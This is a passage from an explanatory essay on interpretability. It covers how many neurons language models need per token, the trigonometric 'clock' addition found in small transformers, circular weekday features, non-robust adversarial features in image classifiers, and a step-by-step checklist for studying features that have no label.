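Other researchers still doubt that neurons are the right units. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. They add that even if every feature were clear, large weights could connect two features that never occur together, so a researcher reading the weights would see a mechanism that the model never uses.

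*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its loss to no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At five words per neuron, describing what the largest model does at a single token would take about 1.4 million words. If Cammarata is right about the neurons, much of the difficulty is the length of the explanation rather than the strangeness of the concepts.

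Cammarata's 90% also depends on how strong a neuron's response must be to count, and on what counts as one job. inneratom-ai plan to test the figure but haven't yet. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so the remaining 2–4% of their poles comes to between 65,000 and 130,000. Some of those could be concepts that nobody can describe. Still, the share of neurons that could be interpreted rose from almost none to a large majority in about three years, through newer models and better tools rather than new human concepts.

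### Adding on a clock

Sometimes researchers have the right units but can't see what those units do because they are describing them in the wrong terms. The best-understood example is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained it to add whole numbers, with the count starting again from 0 after 112. It learned to give the right answer for pairs of numbers it hadn't seen in training.

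A list of the numbers that activate a neuron in such a network looks arbitrary, but plotting the neuron's activity against the numbers in order shows a regular wave. Nanda and colleagues realised that the network represents each number as an angle and adds the numbers by rotation.

For example, on a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. These angles add up to 450°, or one full turn of 360° plus 90°. Since 90° is 3 o'clock, 7 + 8 = 3.

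The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle, and it can combine two points with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine of 210° are −0.866 and −0.5, and those of 240° are −0.5 and −0.866. The first identity gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°, or 3 o'clock.

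To choose an answer, the network in effect gives each possible answer c the score cos(a + b − c), with all three numbers written as angles. The right answer scores 1. On a 12-hour clock, if the right answer is 3, the closest wrong answers, 2 and 4, score 0.87. On a 113-hour clock the closest wrong answers score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate them reliably from the right answer. The network therefore uses five circles at once and moves round each at a different rate, so that a wrong answer with a high score on one circle scores poorly on the others.

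Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. They found the waves in the numbers that represent each input and in the activations of later parts of the network. They also found that sines and cosines at the five rates almost completely described the weights connecting the neurons to the outputs, and that simple products of sines and cosines fit the activity of most neurons. Finally, they removed individual waves from the network. Its performance got worse when they removed any of the five that the explanation relies on, but not when they removed the others.

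The network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to, and few people would think of adding 7 and 8 this way. But mathematicians have known every concept in the explanation for centuries. The hard part was thinking of the explanation, so the case is closer to Kukla's unabducibility than to a missing concept.

A verified explanation of one network may be wrong about another that does the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some networks trained on clock addition average the two points instead of rotating. For example, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3 on a clock. The midpoint of the first pair lies at 225° and that of the second at 45°, on the same line through the centre, so a network can work out the answer from the line. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, because their midpoint is the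 centre of the circle, which has no direction. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned. The averaging method was new to the researchers, but they could explain it in the same familiar terms.

Similar structure exists in full-size models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and gave evidence that the models use rotation to add these numbers.

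### Weekdays on a circle

Circles also cause problems for methods that look for one direction at a time. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51° apart, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51° and Sunday at −51°. Tuesday and Sunday both have a strength of 0.62 along the direction that points to Monday, so they can't be distinguished by that direction alone. A second direction at right angles separates them, with 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday, but on its own it gives little information about which days are close to Monday. Both directions are needed to see the order of the week.

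Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles like this in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. The days of the week formed a circle, and so did the months. They then gave models sums such as "two days from Monday" and moved the starting day to other points on the circle. The models' answers changed to match, so the circle helped produce the answers.

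A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle with separate entries for different places on it. Labels such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would then be correct, but none would show that the days form a cycle. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a worse case. In one language model, words lie along a curve according to how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". More than twenty entries cover this curve, and their automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", terms for statistical correlation, human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles. It would be hard to guess from these labels that the entries concern rhyme, although the concept is easy to understand once the whole curve is visible.

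Looking at one direction at a time can also make an experiment misleading. Goodfire trained a network to predict pictures of a car on a hill, and the network represented the car's position along a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two points, the picture became garbled or the car jumped. Someone who ran only the straight-line test might conclude that the network had no usable representation of position.

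How much this affects the rest of the field is debatable. An earlier post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, argued that most work could adapt to features with several dimensions "with little change". That may be right for the known examples, since people already knew that weekdays repeat and could look for a circle. Adapting is harder when nobody knows what shape to expect, and an unfamiliar shape cut into pieces could easily look like a set of meaningless features.

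### Patterns that people can't see

In all these examples, better tools or ideas led to an explanation that people could understand. The patterns that image classifiers use are a harder case. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a picture of a dog for, say, a frog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the classifier is often responding to real patterns in the images, whereas many had assumed it was simply faulty.

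They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. With two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an opponent makes the worst possible small change, δ, to each picture:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. An artificial example uses colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that in pictures of frogs about half of these numbers, scattered with no visible pattern, are on average 0.005 higher than usual and the rest are 0.005 lower, while in pictures of ships it is the other way round. If the numbers also vary independently by about 0.25, a classifier that uses only one of them is right 51% of the time, and one that uses them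 all is right about 87% of the time. But an opponent can reduce that 87% to 13% by shifting every number 0.01 towards the other class's average, a change too small for anyone to notice.

To test whether real classifiers use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that a trained classifier put it in the wrong class, then labelled it with that class. In one version, the wrong class was always the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". To a person, every label was wrong. They trained a new network on this version and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. A network that had learned what people can see would have labelled every dog "frog". The new network was right 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on a version with random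 wrong labels was right 63% of the time.

So the invisible changes contained information about what frogs look like to a camera, which people had not noticed in well over a century of living with photographs.

Later research has made the result less mysterious but has not overturned it. In replies published later in 2019, Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for part of the 63% but hardly any of the 44%, and Preetum Nakkiran constructed invisible changes that fool a classifier but teach a new network nothing, which shows that some adversarial examples are just faults. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), separated photographs into broad shapes and fine detail. Some classifiers recognised certain pictures from the fine detail alone, which looks almost blank to a person, but failed on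 the broad shapes, which look just like the original.

It is also unclear how much these features reflect the world. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Li, Wang and colleagues, found that they are much less useful to networks trained on unlabeled pictures, so they may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), by Gorton and Lewis, proposes that many adversarial examples come from interference between overlapping ordinary features. This could explain why a small change has a large effect, but it less easily explains the 44%, since the new network learned something that is true of ordinary photographs.

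People may also be able to detect these patterns to some extent. For a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, though they presumably couldn't have described what they were detecting.

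### Does a mathematical description explain a feature?

An optimist could answer that the frog feature is easy to describe mathematically, as a list of 3,072 plus and minus signs. With that list and enough time, a person could calculate the feature for any picture by hand and work out exactly how any change to the picture would affect it.

Rotation on a clock also has a mathematical description, and that one is clearly an explanation. Anyone who learns it can predict the network's answers, see why neighbouring numbers are hardest to tell apart and recognise the same method in a different network. The description is short, and its parts, such as angles and turns, connect to other things people know. People can understand a concept mainly through mathematics, as physicists do with the spin of an electron.

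The list of signs, by contrast, lets a reader calculate the feature but doesn't explain why frogs have this pattern and ships don't. It doesn't help anyone predict whether the feature will still work with a different camera, or recognise a similar feature in larger pictures. The list identifies the feature without interpreting it. If someone discovered a rule behind the signs, for example that they match a fine grid a camera leaves on photographs of wet surfaces, one sentence would replace the list and also show when to expect the feature.

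"Fine detail" is only a small step towards such a rule, because it identifies where in the picture the information is but not what it consists of. Nobody has yet reduced the non-robust features of a standard classifier to a manageable set of rules. Such rules may not exist, and the features may be thousands of tiny correlations with nothing in common. A full description of them would then be too long to be useful, even though all its parts would be familiar (brightness, position, plus and minus). That would still count against the strong form of explanatory optimism, because these features clearly affect what classifiers do.

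### Checks for a feature without a label

When researchers find a feature they can't describe, they can rule out ordinary causes before they suspect that the concept is inexpressible. The order below puts the easier checks first and keeps researchers from looking for meaning in an artifact of the tool.

1. Repeat it. Train the tool again from several random starts and on more data, and see whether the same feature comes back. If it doesn't, check whether the plane or larger region around it does. In that case the region is the thing to explain. It also helps to run the tool on a copy of the network with random weights, since a similar feature there can't reflect anything the network learned.

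2. Change the tool. Look at neurons, a different kind of sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of another size and a neighbouring layer. Plot groups of related features together in case they form a circle or a curve, and use a probe to check for absorption. Natural language autoencoders can suggest descriptions, which then need testing like any others.

3. Intervene. Barez and colleagues recommend asking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone is enough to produce the concept, and whether it affects anything else. Without a label, researchers can ask the same questions about whatever behaviour the feature seems to influence. If it lies on a curve, they should move it along the curve. A feature with no effect may be a duplicate, so they should also suppress similar features at the same time before giving up on it.

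4. Try longer descriptions. Allow a paragraph, a list of exceptions or a formula, and include what comes after the feature in the text as well as what comes before. Test every description on new examples, including near misses. If one sentence predicts 60% of the feature's activity and a page predicts 95%, the concept was complicated but expressible. If accuracy stops rising however much people write, length is probably not the main problem.

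5. Try teaching it. Show people examples with and without the feature and test them on cases they haven't seen, with the control group that the chess study lacked. People who succeed have learned a concept that they can't yet describe, and their own attempts to explain their choices may supply the missing words. If people fail where several kinds of network succeed, the tool is no longer the most likely culprit.
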